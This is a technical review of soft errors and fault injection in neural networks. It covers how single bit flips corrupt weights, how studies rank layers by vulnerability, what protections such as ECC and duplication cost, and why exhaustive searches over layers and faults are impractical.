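# Finding the layers of a neural network most vulnerable to soft errors, and what the search costs

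## Soft errors, fault injection and the reason to protect only some layers

A soft error is a change in one or more bits of a computer's memory or logic that leaves the hardware undamaged, so the circuit works as before once the system writes the correct value back. Radiation is the best-known cause. A high-energy particle ionizes a track through the silicon, and if the charge it deposits exceeds a critical threshold at a transistor, a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse (Ma and Bloom, 2026, *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*). In orbit the particle is often a proton, while nearer the ground it is more often a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower or an alpha particle from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging. In November 2025, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family,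 and asked operators to install software or hardware protection (Airbus, 2025).

Such errors can strike a neural network in many places. The network is a chain of layers, most of which multiply the numbers they receive by a table of learned numbers, called weights. These layers pass the results, called activations, to the next layer. An inference is one pass of one input through the chain. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.04% accuracy. After they flipped one random bit in one random parameter, it read a five as a seven. They picked this case as an illustration, and most single flips do no visible harm.

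Engineers could protect every layer against such flips, but the stronger forms of protection double or triple the computation. They therefore often use selective protection, adding redundancy or error correction only to the layers or bits where it helps most. To find those layers, they rely mainly on fault injection, in which they deliberately flip bits in a running network and observe the effect on the output.

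### Where a flip can strike

A flipped weight affects every inference until the system reloads a clean copy, because weights stay in memory for as long as the network is loaded. An activation exists only briefly, so a flip there normally affects only the inference under way. Flips can also occur in the latches that hold numbers between steps of a calculation. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues injected faults into both the latches and the small memory buffers of a simulated accelerator, a chip built for neural network calculations.

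Which of these places matters most depends on the hardware. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, put one of Google's Trillium accelerators under a proton beam and found that its core logic and on-chip memory were most sensitive to single particle strikes. Most errors there corrupted results without warning. These silent errors occurred about once per 17 rad of radiation. A shielded chip in low orbit would receive an estimated 150 rad a year, so one that ran an inference every second would produce roughly nine silent errors a year, or about one per three million inferences. The team considers that rate probably acceptable for inference and leaves the effect on training open.

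*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports different results for a smaller commodity board running ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, with no protection. All nine failures began under a wide beam that covered the processor, the external memory and other circuitry, and none began under a narrower beam centred on the processor. Nine failures are few, but they suggest that much of the trouble started outside the chip that did the arithmetic. The failures included wrong outputs and loss of availability.

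A particle can also flip several neighbouring bits at once. Ma and Bloom expect this to become more common as manufacturers shrink transistors and stack memory in layers, and in their simulations they set a third of the strikes to hit more than one bit. Most fault-injection work on neural networks still flips a single bit per experiment, because single-bit upsets are the most common.

### What one flip does to a number

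The harm depends heavily on how the computer stores the number. Many deployed networks use 8-bit integers. Quantization produces these by dividing each weight by a scale factor and rounding the result to a whole number between −128 and 127. With a scale factor of 0.01, the integer 20 represents a weight of 0.20. When set to 1, each of the lower seven bits adds a fixed amount (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64), and the top bit subtracts 128.

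The 32-bit floating-point format, known as FP32, works more like scientific notation. Bit 31 holds the sign. Bits 23 to 30 hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number as a power of two, and bits 0 to 22 hold the mantissa, which supplies the digits. For ordinary values the rule is

value = (−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127),

where the fraction comes from the mantissa bits. The number 0.2 has an exponent field of 124 and a fraction of 0.6, since 1.6 × 2^−3 = 0.2. The table shows the effect of one flip on a weight of 0.2 in each format.

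| Format | Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | bit 0, the lowest | 0.21 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | bit 6, worth 64 | 0.84 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | bit 7, the sign bit | −1.08 |
| FP32 | bit 0, the lowest mantissa bit | 0.19999999 |
| FP32 | bit 22, the top mantissa bit | 0.1375 |
| FP32 | bit 23, the lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| FP32 | bit 30, the top exponent bit | 6.8 × 10^37 |
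| FP32 | bit 31, the sign bit | −0.2 |

The jump to 6.8 × 10^37 is a real case. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced it through a language model on a graphics processor. One flip turned a value of about 0.2 into that number, later instructions multiplied other values by it, and the model's output was wrong.

The top exponent bit does so much damage because flipping it from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies a number of magnitude below 1 by 2^128. For magnitudes from 1 up to 2, the flip fills the exponent field with ones, which FP32 reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), an undefined result. For magnitudes of 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the number almost to zero. Weights mostly lie well below 2 in magnitude, so a flip of this bit usually goes from 0 to 1. In their fault injections,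 Li and colleagues also found that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits corrupted the output more often than flips from 1 to 0.

Storing weights as integers limits how far a bit flip can change them. Any flip in an 8-bit integer leaves a value between −128 and 127 (*TFL*, 2026), whereas flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point number can produce infinity. According to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), an integer flip adds a bounded error while an exponent flip multiplies the value. However, the scale factor is often a floating-point number itself, and a flip in it rescales every weight that shares it. Ma and Bloom assume that the scale factors are safe from flips, so their results for 8-bit networks do not cover this case.

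Flipping a higher bit does not always do more harm than flipping a lower one, because later layers can hide a large error and let a smaller one through. Ma and Bloom cite earlier work on small quantized networks, called PrioriFI, in which the higher bit was not the more harmful one in a large fraction of the pairs compared. Engineers therefore measure the damage, and in floating-point networks the measured failures cluster very strongly on the top exponent bit.

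### One fault injection, step by step

*SENTRY* (Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which are image-recognition networks built on the same design as language models. Its procedure is typical for faults in stored weights.

1. Run the undamaged network on a fixed set of test inputs and record its accuracy. For their smaller network Bhaduri and colleagues used 1,000 satellite images.
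2. Pick a weight and a bit position at random, and save a clean copy of the block of weights that contains it.
3. Flip the bit. In code this means reading the 32 bits of the weight as an integer, applying an exclusive-or with 2^b, where b is the bit position, and reading the result as a floating-point number again.
4. Run the same inputs through the damaged network.
5. Compare the new accuracy with the clean one and file the result under an outcome.
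6. Put the clean copy back before the next trial.

Skipping the last step would ruin the data, because faults would accumulate from trial to trial. Chai and colleagues found that, averaged over six language models, one fault per run led to a wrong output or a crash in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%.

Injecting faults into activations or arithmetic follows the same pattern, except that the flip has to happen while the network is running. A researcher can attach code to a layer to alter one activation as it passes through. Chai and colleagues worked at a lower level, changing a bit in a processor register at a randomly chosen instruction.

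Researchers usually sort the results into three groups. A fault is masked if the output stays the same. It causes silent data corruption if the output is wrong and nothing warns the user, as with the misread five. It causes a detected error if the program crashes or the system reports a failure. Infinities and NaNs fall between the last two groups because a program can finish normally and return a meaningless result, but a simple check on the numbers would catch it.

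How often an injected fault causes a crash depends on where it is injected. More than 90% of the crashes that Chai and colleagues saw came from identifiable errors such as out-of-range or misaligned memory addresses, which occur because graphics processors also use arithmetic to compute addresses. Weights are never used as addresses, so experiments that flip bits only in weights will show almost none of these crashes and will tend to understate how often soft errors crash a processor. Comparing failure figures across papers therefore requires checking where each one injected faults.

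Studies also define a wrong answer differently. Li and colleagues focus on whether the top-ranked class changes. Chai and colleagues count any change in the generated text, even a single token (a word or piece of a word). Bhaduri and colleagues count a failure only when accuracy over the test set drops by more than a set tolerance.

Many faults never change the network's prediction. Some layers replace negative numbers with zero, others keep only the largest of several values, and normalization layers pull unusually large activations back towards their usual range. A classifier's prediction also stays the same as long as its top-ranked class does not change. Li and colleagues compared activations before and after injection and found that large deviations were the ones likely to change the prediction, which fits the damage done by flips in exponent bits.

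Researchers can rarely test every possible fault, so they test a random sample and estimate the failure rate (the share of faults that spoil the output) with a margin of error and a confidence level. Bhaduri and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 2.93% with a margin of 0.34 percentage points at 99% confidence. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 99 in 100 of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate.

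Random sampling suits accidental soft errors. But in a deliberate bit-flip attack, the subject of *TFL*, an adversary picks the most damaging bits, so a low failure rate under random flips does not show that a network can withstand an attack.

### Protection and what it costs

The standard protection for stored data is an error-correcting code (ECC). The memory keeps a few check bits beside each group of data bits, computed so that a single flip produces a pattern that identifies the damaged position. With r check bits there are 2^r patterns, which must cover every data bit, every check bit and the case of no error, so d data bits need r + d ≤ 2^r − 1. For 100 data bits, seven check bits are enough, while triplication needs 200 extra bits for two spare copies. *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that the code needs 3.5% of the extra memory area of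 triplication, but about 3.5 times as much protection logic. The common variant, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), adds one more check bit so that it can correct one flipped bit and detect two. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) uses this code.

SECDED protects poorly against bursts. Ma and Bloom estimated how much longer it would let a system run before reloading clean weights. The median factor was 1.62 when they allowed the prediction error to rise by 5%, but only 1.07 when they allowed a 50% rise. Their simulated strikes flip runs of adjacent bits, sometimes very long ones. SECDED would probably do better on the many memories that spread neighbouring cells over different code words, so that a burst leaves one error in each.

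ECC also doesn't protect the arithmetic, and the traditional way to do that is to repeat the work. In duplication with comparison, the system runs a layer twice and runs it again if the results differ. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) runs three copies and takes a majority vote, which requires more than three times the chip area and power, according to Ma and Bloom. This kind of duplication catches faults in the computation but misses faults in memory, because running a layer twice on the same damaged weights gives the same wrong answer both times.

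Checksums add less computation. The system computes a few sums alongside each matrix multiplication and checks that they agree with the result. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (2024) puts the added computation at about 10%. Cano-Páez and colleagues object that these methods protect the operations and are unsuitable for errors in the stored parameters.

The case for protecting only some layers is stronger on some systems than on others. Ranking layers by their sensitivity to single bit flips in stored weights is of little use on a server whose memory already has ECC. The ranking is much more useful on the commodity hardware in small satellites, whose memory typically has no ECC, and wherever the remaining option is to repeat computation.

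Li and colleagues studied hardened latches, which resist particle strikes but take up more area. The strongest type, a triplicated latch, needs 3.5 times the area. By matching the type of latch to the sensitivity of each bit, they could cut the latch failure rate by a factor of 100 with only about 20% more latch area.

The other set concerns whole layers. In *Selective Hardening of CNNs based on Layer Vulnerability Estimation*, Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues duplicated layers in four small networks on an embedded graphics processor. In one that predicts steering angles, each convolution layer (a layer that slides small filters over an image) took between 76 and 85 milliseconds to run and the check on its result took less than half a millisecond, so nearly all the time added by duplication was the second run. With no protection, PilotNet, another steering network, still gave a usable output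 after 96% of faults, compared with 64% for a traffic-sign classifier. For PilotNet and for an image classifier, leaving some layers unduplicated saved about 150 milliseconds and lowered robustness by only about 1% compared with duplicating every layer. Bolchini and colleagues calculated these figures with a formula that treats a duplicated layer as perfectly safe, which somewhat overstates the benefit of duplication.

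Savings like these depend on choosing the right layers. Cano-Páez and colleagues point out that the injection campaign must be statistically accurate before anyone can trust its list of critical layers, and that engineers then need another campaign to validate the protected design. Even a small network has millions of bits to flip and a great many possible combinations of layers to protect, so the search itself can become the most time-consuming part of the work.

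## Choosing the fault model and the score that ranks the layers

Researchers usually call a layer vulnerable if a fault in it corrupts the network's output more often than the same kind of fault in other layers. This definition doesn't specify where the faults strike, how many strike at once, or what counts as corrupted output. Researchers make these choices differently, which can change the ranking of the layers.

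In 2018 Brandon Reagen and colleagues presented Ares, a framework for injecting faults into neural networks, and concluded that the resilience of a network's layers can differ by a factor of up to 2,781. A difference that large would be a strong reason to protect only a few layers. However, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, note that Subho Banerjee and colleagues reached a different conclusion using fault injection based on Bayesian statistics. They also compare two estimates of the bit error rate (the probability that any given bit flips) at which accuracy begins to suffer. Accuracy dropped sharply at one flip per 10 million bits in the Ares experiments, while another group saw it start to fall only above one per 100,000. Huang and colleagues think both experiments are correct and attribute the hundredfold difference mainly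 to different quantization settings.

### What counts as a failure

Counting failures by the drop in test-set accuracy requires a threshold, which counting changed top predictions does not. Bhaduri and colleagues sorted the flips in their vision transformer into six outcomes: infinities or NaNs, accuracy below 20%, accuracy between 20% and 50%, a smaller but significant drop, a minor drop, and no loss. They counted everything worse than a minor drop as a failure. Including minor drops would have raised the failure rate from 2.93% to 4.35%. The network collapsed altogether in 450 of the 485 failures, so any sensible threshold would count most of them.

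Counting crashes as failures can change what an engineer should protect first. Chai and colleagues flipped chosen bit positions in the registers of a graphics processor (GPU) while it ran language models. Flips in bits 0 to 12 crashed the program 17% of the time on average but silently changed the text in fewer than 1% of runs. Flips in bit 30 changed the text in up to 24% of runs. An engineer worried about silent errors would therefore protect bit 30 first. An engineer worried about crashes would do better to protect the integer instructions that compute memory addresses, because flips in every bit position cause crashes fairly often.

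A stricter criterion counts only the wrong answers that are dangerous. Rahman, Laskar and Li point out in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning* that a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a cab will still brake, while one that mistakes it for an albatross may not. They grouped the classes accordingly and injected single faults into layer outputs, 1,000 per layer. On a standard set of photographs, faults changed the classification in 1% to 4% of runs. About a quarter of the resulting mistakes were dangerous, compared with fewer than a tenth of the networks' ordinary mistakes. They scored each layer by the share of its misclassifications that were dangerous, and the first and last layers scored highest. Because the score is a share, a layer that rarely causes errors can still score high.

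The score also depends on the test inputs. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* reports that some inputs are extremely sensitive to soft errors, and that the spread of sensitivity across inputs depends strongly on the number of injected errors. Chai and colleagues saw similar differences between tasks. With eight faults per run, some of their models still answered a school mathematics problem correctly about 60% of the time. GPT-2, an older language model, fell from 68.6% to below 10% on a passage of encyclopedia text.

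### Failure rate and exposure

A layer's failure rate leaves out its exposure, which is the number of faults likely to land there. Multiplying the two gives the number of failures that the layer causes:

failures per year = λ × B × T × p,

where λ is the number of flips per bit per year, B is the number of bits in the layer, T is the fraction of the time that those bits hold data the network still needs, and p is the failure rate. Stored weights are needed all the time, so T is 1 for every layer and only the size matters. For activations and registers T can vary a great deal.

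Failure rate and exposure can rank layers very differently, as they did in the smaller vision transformer that Bhaduri and colleagues tested. The part with the highest failure rate was the final normalization layer, which rescales the numbers just before they reach the classifier. The next highest was one of the twelve transformer blocks, the large repeated units that make up most of the network.

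| | Final normalization layer | Transformer block 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 384 | 444,864 |
| Failure rate | 11.11% | 4.29% |
| Chance that a random weight flip lands here | 0.007% | 8.05% |
| Flips anywhere in the network per failure caused here | about 130,000 | about 290 |
| Memory for two spare copies | 3 KB | 3.6 MB |

If all weights are equally likely to flip, the block causes about 450 times as many failures as the normalization layer, even though a flip in the block is less than half as likely to cause a failure. The figure is rough because each trial picked a table of weights at random and then a weight within it, so weights in small tables were more likely to be flipped.

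The two numbers serve different purposes. The block matters more to an engineer who wants to know where the network's failures come from. If only a few kilobytes are available for protection, the normalization layer is the better place to start, because each parameter protected there prevents about 2.6 times as many failures as one protected in the block. Protecting that layer takes very little memory, but it will hardly change how often the whole network fails.

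The time factor shows up in hardware experiments. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) describes injecting faults into a network with one-bit weights on a reprogrammable chip. Only about 0.12% of the faults caused critical errors, and by far the largest share of those came from the first layer. The paper attributes this partly to the layer receiving the most faults, since it used the most flip-flops (circuits that each hold one bit) and ran the longest. A single 32-bit register caused most of the layer's critical errors, and protecting it would take far fewer resources than protecting the whole layer.

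### Injecting into one layer or sparing one layer

Researchers who inject many faults at once use two main designs. They either inject faults into only one layer and measure how much accuracy falls, or keep one or a few layers free of faults, inject faults everywhere else and measure how much accuracy this saves. The second design imitates protecting those layers, so it is closer to what engineers want to know. Huang and colleagues used it to check their choice of layers in VGGNet-11, an image classifier, keeping three of its eight convolution layers free of faults at a time.

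When faults are so rare that two seldom occur together, the designs give the same ranking, because the total expected loss is the sum of the losses that each layer causes on its own. Sparing a layer removes exactly its own term. At high fault rates the losses no longer add up this way, because accuracy cannot fall below random guessing. Huang and colleagues describe accuracy under faults with an S-shaped curve that starts at the clean accuracy and levels off at one divided by the number of classes.

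For example, a made-up network has three layers, ten classes and a clean accuracy of 90%. At the high fault rate, faults in layers A, B and C would lower accuracy by 100, 90 and 30 percentage points if accuracy had no lower limit. Losses from different layers add up, but accuracy stops falling at 10%. At the low rate, the losses are 1, 0.9 and 0.3 points.

| Layer | High rate: only this layer faulty | High rate: only this layer clean | Low rate: only this layer faulty | Low rate: only this layer clean |
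|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 89.7% | 88.1% |

At the low rate, both designs rank the layers A, B, C. At the high rate, injecting into one layer shows that A and B are both fragile but not which is more so. Sparing one layer shows no benefit from protecting any single layer, because faults in the other two are enough to ruin the network's accuracy. Protecting A and B together, however, would bring accuracy back to 60%. In a real experiment the tied cells would differ slightly by chance, and a ranking based on those differences would be meaningless.

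An engineer can avoid this by first injecting faults into the whole network and choosing a fault rate at which accuracy falls only partway to chance. If accuracy is at chance, keeping one layer at a time free of faults will not rank the layers, and the engineer has to keep several fault-free at once or use a lower rate.

### Rankings made at high fault rates

Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, used the one-layer design on five image classifiers. They damaged one layer at a time, giving each weight or activation in it a 1% chance of a fault, and flipped one bit of the 16-bit integer form of each number selected. They repeated this 50 times per layer on a fixed set of 512 images. A layer's score is the average drop in accuracy:

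S = (1/N) × Σ (clean accuracy − accuracy in trial k), summed over the N = 50 trials.

They then averaged the scores over seven fault modes: flips in the lowest bits, in the higher bits, in the sign bit and in random bits, plus burst, structured and targeted faults.

| Network | Highest-scoring layer | Score (points) | Runner-up | Score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | second convolution | 57.85 | first convolution | 36.35 |
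| ResNet18 | first convolution | 39.25 | a convolution in an early block | 15.89 |
| SqueezeNet | first convolution | 31.53 | part of an early module | 24.05 |
| MobileNetV2 | a convolution in block 2 | 20.37 | a convolution in block 7 | 18.36 |
| VGG16 | final classifier | 18.25 | an early convolution | 15.14 |

Early layers rank as the most vulnerable in most of these networks, but VGG16's most vulnerable layer is its last, so a rule such as "protect the first layer" would miss it. Debnath and colleagues conclude that each network needs its own measurements.

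It is much less clear that the ranking holds for soft errors in ordinary use. Giving each 16-bit number a 1% chance of having one bit flipped averages one flip per 1,600 bits, or nearly 6,000 damaged weights per trial in a ResNet18 layer of average size. By contrast, the proton tests described above suggested that Google's accelerator would have about nine silent errors a year.

The ranking of two layers can change with the fault rate. In an invented example, layer P has 1,000 weights, of which 10 are critical, meaning that damage to any one of them ruins the output. Layer Q has 100,000 weights, of which 100 are critical. A single fault ruins the output 1% of the time in P and 0.1% of the time in Q, so P is ten times as fragile. If every weight instead has a 1% chance of damage, the chance that at least one critical weight is damaged is 1 − 0.99^10, or 10%, in P and 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%,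 in Q, so Q ranks as more vulnerable. The high-rate score includes exposure, because a bigger layer receives more faults. That can be an advantage, since Q would also cause ten times as many failures as P under rare faults. But the score is no longer a failure rate per fault, and multiplying it by the layer's size would count exposure twice.

Two other features of the experiment make its ranking harder to transfer. First, thousands of small errors can together cause a wrong answer even if each alone would be harmless, so the score may reflect a kind of damage that single faults never do. Second, the score averages over very different kinds of fault. Random flips at a 10% rate across the whole of ResNet18 lower accuracy by about 21 points, yet the first convolution alone scores 39 points at a 1% rate. The burst, structured and targeted modes, which the whole-network comparisons leave out,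 probably account for much of that score. Targeted faults in particular are a poor model of accidental ones.

Debnath and colleagues ranked layers to decide which of two accelerators should run each one. In whole-network tests at a 10% fault rate, their method raised average accuracy from 47.49% to 57.30%. When they gave every layer the same score instead of its measured one, accuracy still reached 55.03%, so the ranking added only 2.27 of the 9.81 points gained. At a 1% rate, the whole method gained between 0.48 and 1.26 points, depending on the network. This suggests that the ranking would be worth little when faults are rare, at least for this use, but they did not test single faults, so this remains uncertain.

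### Faults that build up over time

Accumulated flips fall between the extremes of single faults and mass corruption. On a small satellite that rarely reloads its weights, flips arrive one at a time and stay, so it is useful to know how many a layer can take. *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a simple microcontroller running small networks that classify satellite images. Its program flips one random bit in a layer's stored weights, runs the test images and compares each output with that of the undamaged network. If all outputs match, it flips another bit and leaves the earlier flips in place. When an output differs, it records the flips, reloads clean weights and starts again, until it has collected 100 such failures for the layer.

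Guimarães and colleagues found that the first layers were the most vulnerable. They also compared two ways of storing 4-bit weights: packed, with two weights in each byte, and unpacked, with one weight per byte and the other four bits as padding. Packed networks tolerated fewer flips, and they conclude that packing severely weakens a network.

That conclusion holds per flip, but not necessarily over time, because an unpacked network takes up twice as much memory and so receives flips twice as fast. If the packed version of a layer fails after 10 flips on average, and the unpacked version after 20 because half of its flips land harmlessly in the padding, both would last equally long in orbit. Packing shortens a network's life only if the number of flips it tolerates falls by more than half. Likewise, a first layer that fails after few flips may still outlast a later one if it is so small that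 flips rarely hit it.

Guimarães and colleagues also found that low-order bits caused most of the silent errors, even though flipping a high-order bit changes an integer weight more. They report that flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights, and in the padding of unpacked ones, tended to crash the program. Crashes don't count as silent errors, which would make the low-order bits look worse by comparison. They do not explain how a damaged weight causes a crash. The networks had only two to four layers and at most 3,744 weights, so the results are weak evidence about larger networks.

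### Weights, instructions and hardware bits

Where faults are injected can reverse the ranking of layers. Bhaduri and colleagues found normalization layers to be among the most vulnerable parts of their vision transformers. Chai and colleagues injected 5,000 single faults into each of six language models as the GPU executed its instructions, and found normalization layers to be the least vulnerable of the four kinds of component they compared. Fewer than about 2% of the faults that disturbed a normalization layer's output changed the model's final output. The share was roughly 3% to 6% for the attention and feed-forward layers, which do most of the computing. It was highest for the output head, the last layer, which produces a score for each possible next word, and exceeded 18% for that layer in the smallest Qwen3 model.

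Much of the difference probably comes from what the fault damages. A normalization layer multiplies each feature by a stored scale factor, so one damaged factor distorts that feature across the whole image. After the final normalization layer, only the classifier remains. A bit flip in a register usually corrupts one intermediate result, and the normalization layer's rescaling can shrink a large error.

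The scores differ as well. Chai and colleagues divided the number of wrong final outputs by the number of faults that visibly changed the component's own output. Bhaduri and colleagues divided by all faults injected, so a component whose output rarely changes when a fault is injected would look much less vulnerable by their measure. The two teams also tested different kinds of network and applied different failure criteria, so neither result refutes the other. The weight experiments are the better guide for an engineer worried about damaged memory, and the instruction experiments for one worried about damaged computation.

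Results from one model may not transfer to a larger version of the same model either. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, no layer's error rate reached 10%. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the first layer's error rate was close to 30%, while the rates for the middle and later layers were much lower. GPT-2 Large had weak layers at the start and others scattered through the network, including layers 13, 21, 23 and 27.

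Instruction-level injection also leaves out part of what happens on a real chip. *GPU Reliability Assessment*, by Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, tested 11 general GPU programs in two ways. At the software level, it flipped bits in the results of executed instructions. At the hardware level, it simulated the chip and flipped bits anywhere in its registers, shared memory and caches, whether or not the program was using them. The two methods disagreed about which program was more vulnerable in 23 of the 55 pairs of programs, or 42%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

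One cause is that software-level injection always hits data in use, whereas a particle often hits storage that is empty or holds data the program has finished with. The software method rated LUD, which factorizes matrices, as far more vulnerable than HotSpot, a heat simulation. The hardware method rated HotSpot as more vulnerable, partly because it kept more of the chip's storage in use. The software method also damages a value for only one instruction, while a flipped register can feed several instructions before the program overwrites it. And it leaves out cases where the hardware discards a damaged copy from a cache and later fetches a good one.

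The same blind spots can make protection look more effective than it is. When Yang and colleagues ran every program in triplicate with a majority vote, software-level tests found no silent errors, but hardware-level tests still found some. A flip can corrupt a finished result in the cache on its way to memory, and because no later instruction reads that result, no software check can catch the error.

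These were general programs, and a count of pairs treats a near-tie as a full disagreement, so the 42% does not apply directly to the layers of a neural network. Still, layers, like programs, differ in how much of a chip's storage they occupy and for how long. Chai and colleagues built their tool on NVBitFI, the injector that Yang and colleagues used for their software-level tests, so their ranking of components may have the same weakness. Checking that ranking at the hardware level would take a lot of machine time. Yang and colleagues' hardware-level experiments took 1,258 machine-days, compared with 10 for their software-level ones.

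## Counting the cost of an exhaustive analysis

Software-level injection takes much less compute than simulating a chip, but it is still slow when an engineer wants to test everything. The compute is easiest to measure in inferences, and the number needed depends on what the engineer is testing.

To test every single fault, the engineer flips each bit in turn and runs all the test images each time:

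inferences = faults × images.

To test every set of layers, the engineer spares one set at a time from random faults:

inferences = sets × images × repeats.

The repeats are needed because the faults are random. Each draw of bit flips at the same bit error rate gives a slightly different accuracy, so the engineer has to average over several draws. Testing a single fault needs no repeats, since flipping the same bit on the same image gives the same output every time.

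When faults are rare enough that the losses from different layers can be added together, testing every fault individually is enough to rank every set of layers, so there is no need to test each fault with each set. Testing the sets themselves matters at higher fault rates.

### How fast the number of sets grows

Suppose an engineer can protect k of a network's N layers. There are N choices for the first layer, N − 1 for the next and so on, which gives N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1) ordered lists. Each set appears in k! of those lists, once for every order, so the number of sets is

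C(N,k) = N(N − 1)…(N − k + 1) / k!.

There are 8 × 7 × 6 / 6 = 56 ways to choose three of the eight convolution layers in VGGNet-11. The table also covers ResNet-20 (20 layers), MobileNetV2 (54 layers) and a network with 153 layers. Its last column counts every possible choice of layers to protect, from none to all.

| Layers (N) | Sets of 3 | Sets of 5 | All subsets (2^N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 56 | 256 |
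| 20 | 1,140 | 15,504 | 1,048,576 |
| 54 | 24,804 | 3,162,510 | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| 153 | 585,276 | 654,045,930 | 1.1 × 10^46 |

When k is fixed and N is much larger, all k factors in the numerator are close to N, so the count is roughly N^k/k!. For 153 layers and k = 5 this gives 699 million, about 7% too high. The count grows polynomially with N, and doubling the number of layers from 153 to 306 multiplies the number of five-layer sets by about 33.

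The number of sets to compare grows exponentially if k rises in proportion to N. An engineer who always protects a tenth of the layers has 190 sets to compare in a 20-layer network, 91,390 in a 40-layer one and 29 billion in an 80-layer one. Huang and colleagues write that measuring layers one at a time can achieve "exponential acceleration" for deeper networks. That holds only if the number of protected layers grows with depth. For a fixed k, the saving is a factor of C(N,k)/N, which is polynomial in N.

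In practice k is often not fixed in advance, because engineers usually have a limit on extra computation and some layers take more computation to repeat than others. Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *R2F*, look for the set of layers that gives the highest accuracy while keeping the added computation under a limit. Repeating several layers that need little computation may help more than repeating one that needs a lot, so a complete search has to compare sets of different sizes. If the limit is a fixed share of the network's computation, the number of sets that fit within it usually still grows exponentially with the number of layers.

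### From sets to years

Huang and colleagues work through the 153-layer case with k = 5, assuming 1,000 test images per set and a speed of 50 images a second, so each set takes 20 seconds. The 654,045,930 sets would then take 13.1 billion seconds, or about 415 years, which they round to 420. Measuring each layer once takes 3,060 seconds, or 51 minutes. They use a statistical model to predict the result for any set from these single-layer runs.

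The 415-year estimate assumes only one run per set. With 50 repeats, the number Debnath and colleagues used for each layer, the search would take more than 20,000 years. The runs are independent, though, so a thousand machines could finish one run per set in about five months. At 20 seconds per set, a single machine could test every set of three layers in about 135 days for the 153-layer network and in less than six days for one with 54 layers.

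Xu and colleagues give a similar example for ResNet50, an image classifier. They count 50 layers and protect five, which makes 2,118,760 sets. At 16 seconds each, the search would take more than 392 days. They avoid it with a greedy search, which protects the single most useful layer, then tests which second layer helps most alongside it, and so on. This takes 50 + 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 = 240 runs, or 64 minutes. (The general formula printed with their algorithm gives 1,260 runs for these values. The correct one is k(2N − k + 1)/2.)

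A greedy search can miss layers that help only when protected together. In the made-up three-layer network described earlier, protecting any one layer at the high fault rate gains nothing, so the layers would tie and the search would choose its first one at random. If it picked C, the second step would also be a tie, and the search would miss A and B, the only pair that helps. A lower fault rate would avoid such ties.

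### How many faults there are

The number of possible single-bit flips in a network's stored weights is the number of weights times the bits in each, so it grows in proportion to the size of the network. *DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) gives 357 million for the convolution layers of ResNet-18 and 681 million for those of ResNet-34, both in 32-bit format.

The number of activation faults also depends on the size of the input image. In the same count, ResNet-18 has 21 million possible activation faults with the small CIFAR-100 test images and 70 million with the larger ImageNet images, while the number of weight faults barely changes. Activations also take new values for every image, so each image needs its own injections. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) list 232 million activation faults for DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, and consider exhaustive testing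 infeasible at the scale of ImageNet.

Below the software level, a particle can strike a circuit at any moment, so the number of possible faults also multiplies with the number of clock cycles. The binarized network in *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* uses 6,462 flip-flops and takes 235 clock cycles to classify one image, which gives 1.5 million possible flip-flop faults per image. *Thales* (2022) simulated a fault in every bit of every flip-flop at every cycle for one small synthetic convolution layer. This took 2.629 billion injections and 216,000 processor-hours, or about 25 years on a single processor.

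There are far more ways to flip several bits at once than to flip one. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues counted the possible faults in the convolution layers of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, which hold 5.8 million weights. They found 186 million single-bit faults, 5.8 billion double-bit faults and 173 billion triple-bit faults, and estimated that testing them all would take thousands of years. Their totals count each pair of bits twice and each triple six times, once for every order. Counting each fault once leaves 2.9 billion double-bit and 29 billion triple-bit faults, which is still far too many to test.

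Even these figures include only flips within one weight. There are about 1.7 × 10^16 ways to flip two bits anywhere in the same layers, and n bits have 2^n possible patterns of flips. Ahmadilivani and colleagues say they analyse only single flips because there are so many combinations. They also cite evidence that tests covering all single-bit faults catch the vast majority of multiple-bit faults.

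### Campaigns that tested every fault

Some researchers have run complete campaigns on small networks. The largest software-level campaigns in this report come from *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, by Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues. They injected every possible stuck-at fault, which holds a bit permanently at 0 or 1, into the weights of ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2, and ran all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after each injection. The table compares their campaigns with the estimate by Bhaduri and colleagues for ViT-Tiny, the smaller of their two vision transformers.

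| | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-Tiny |
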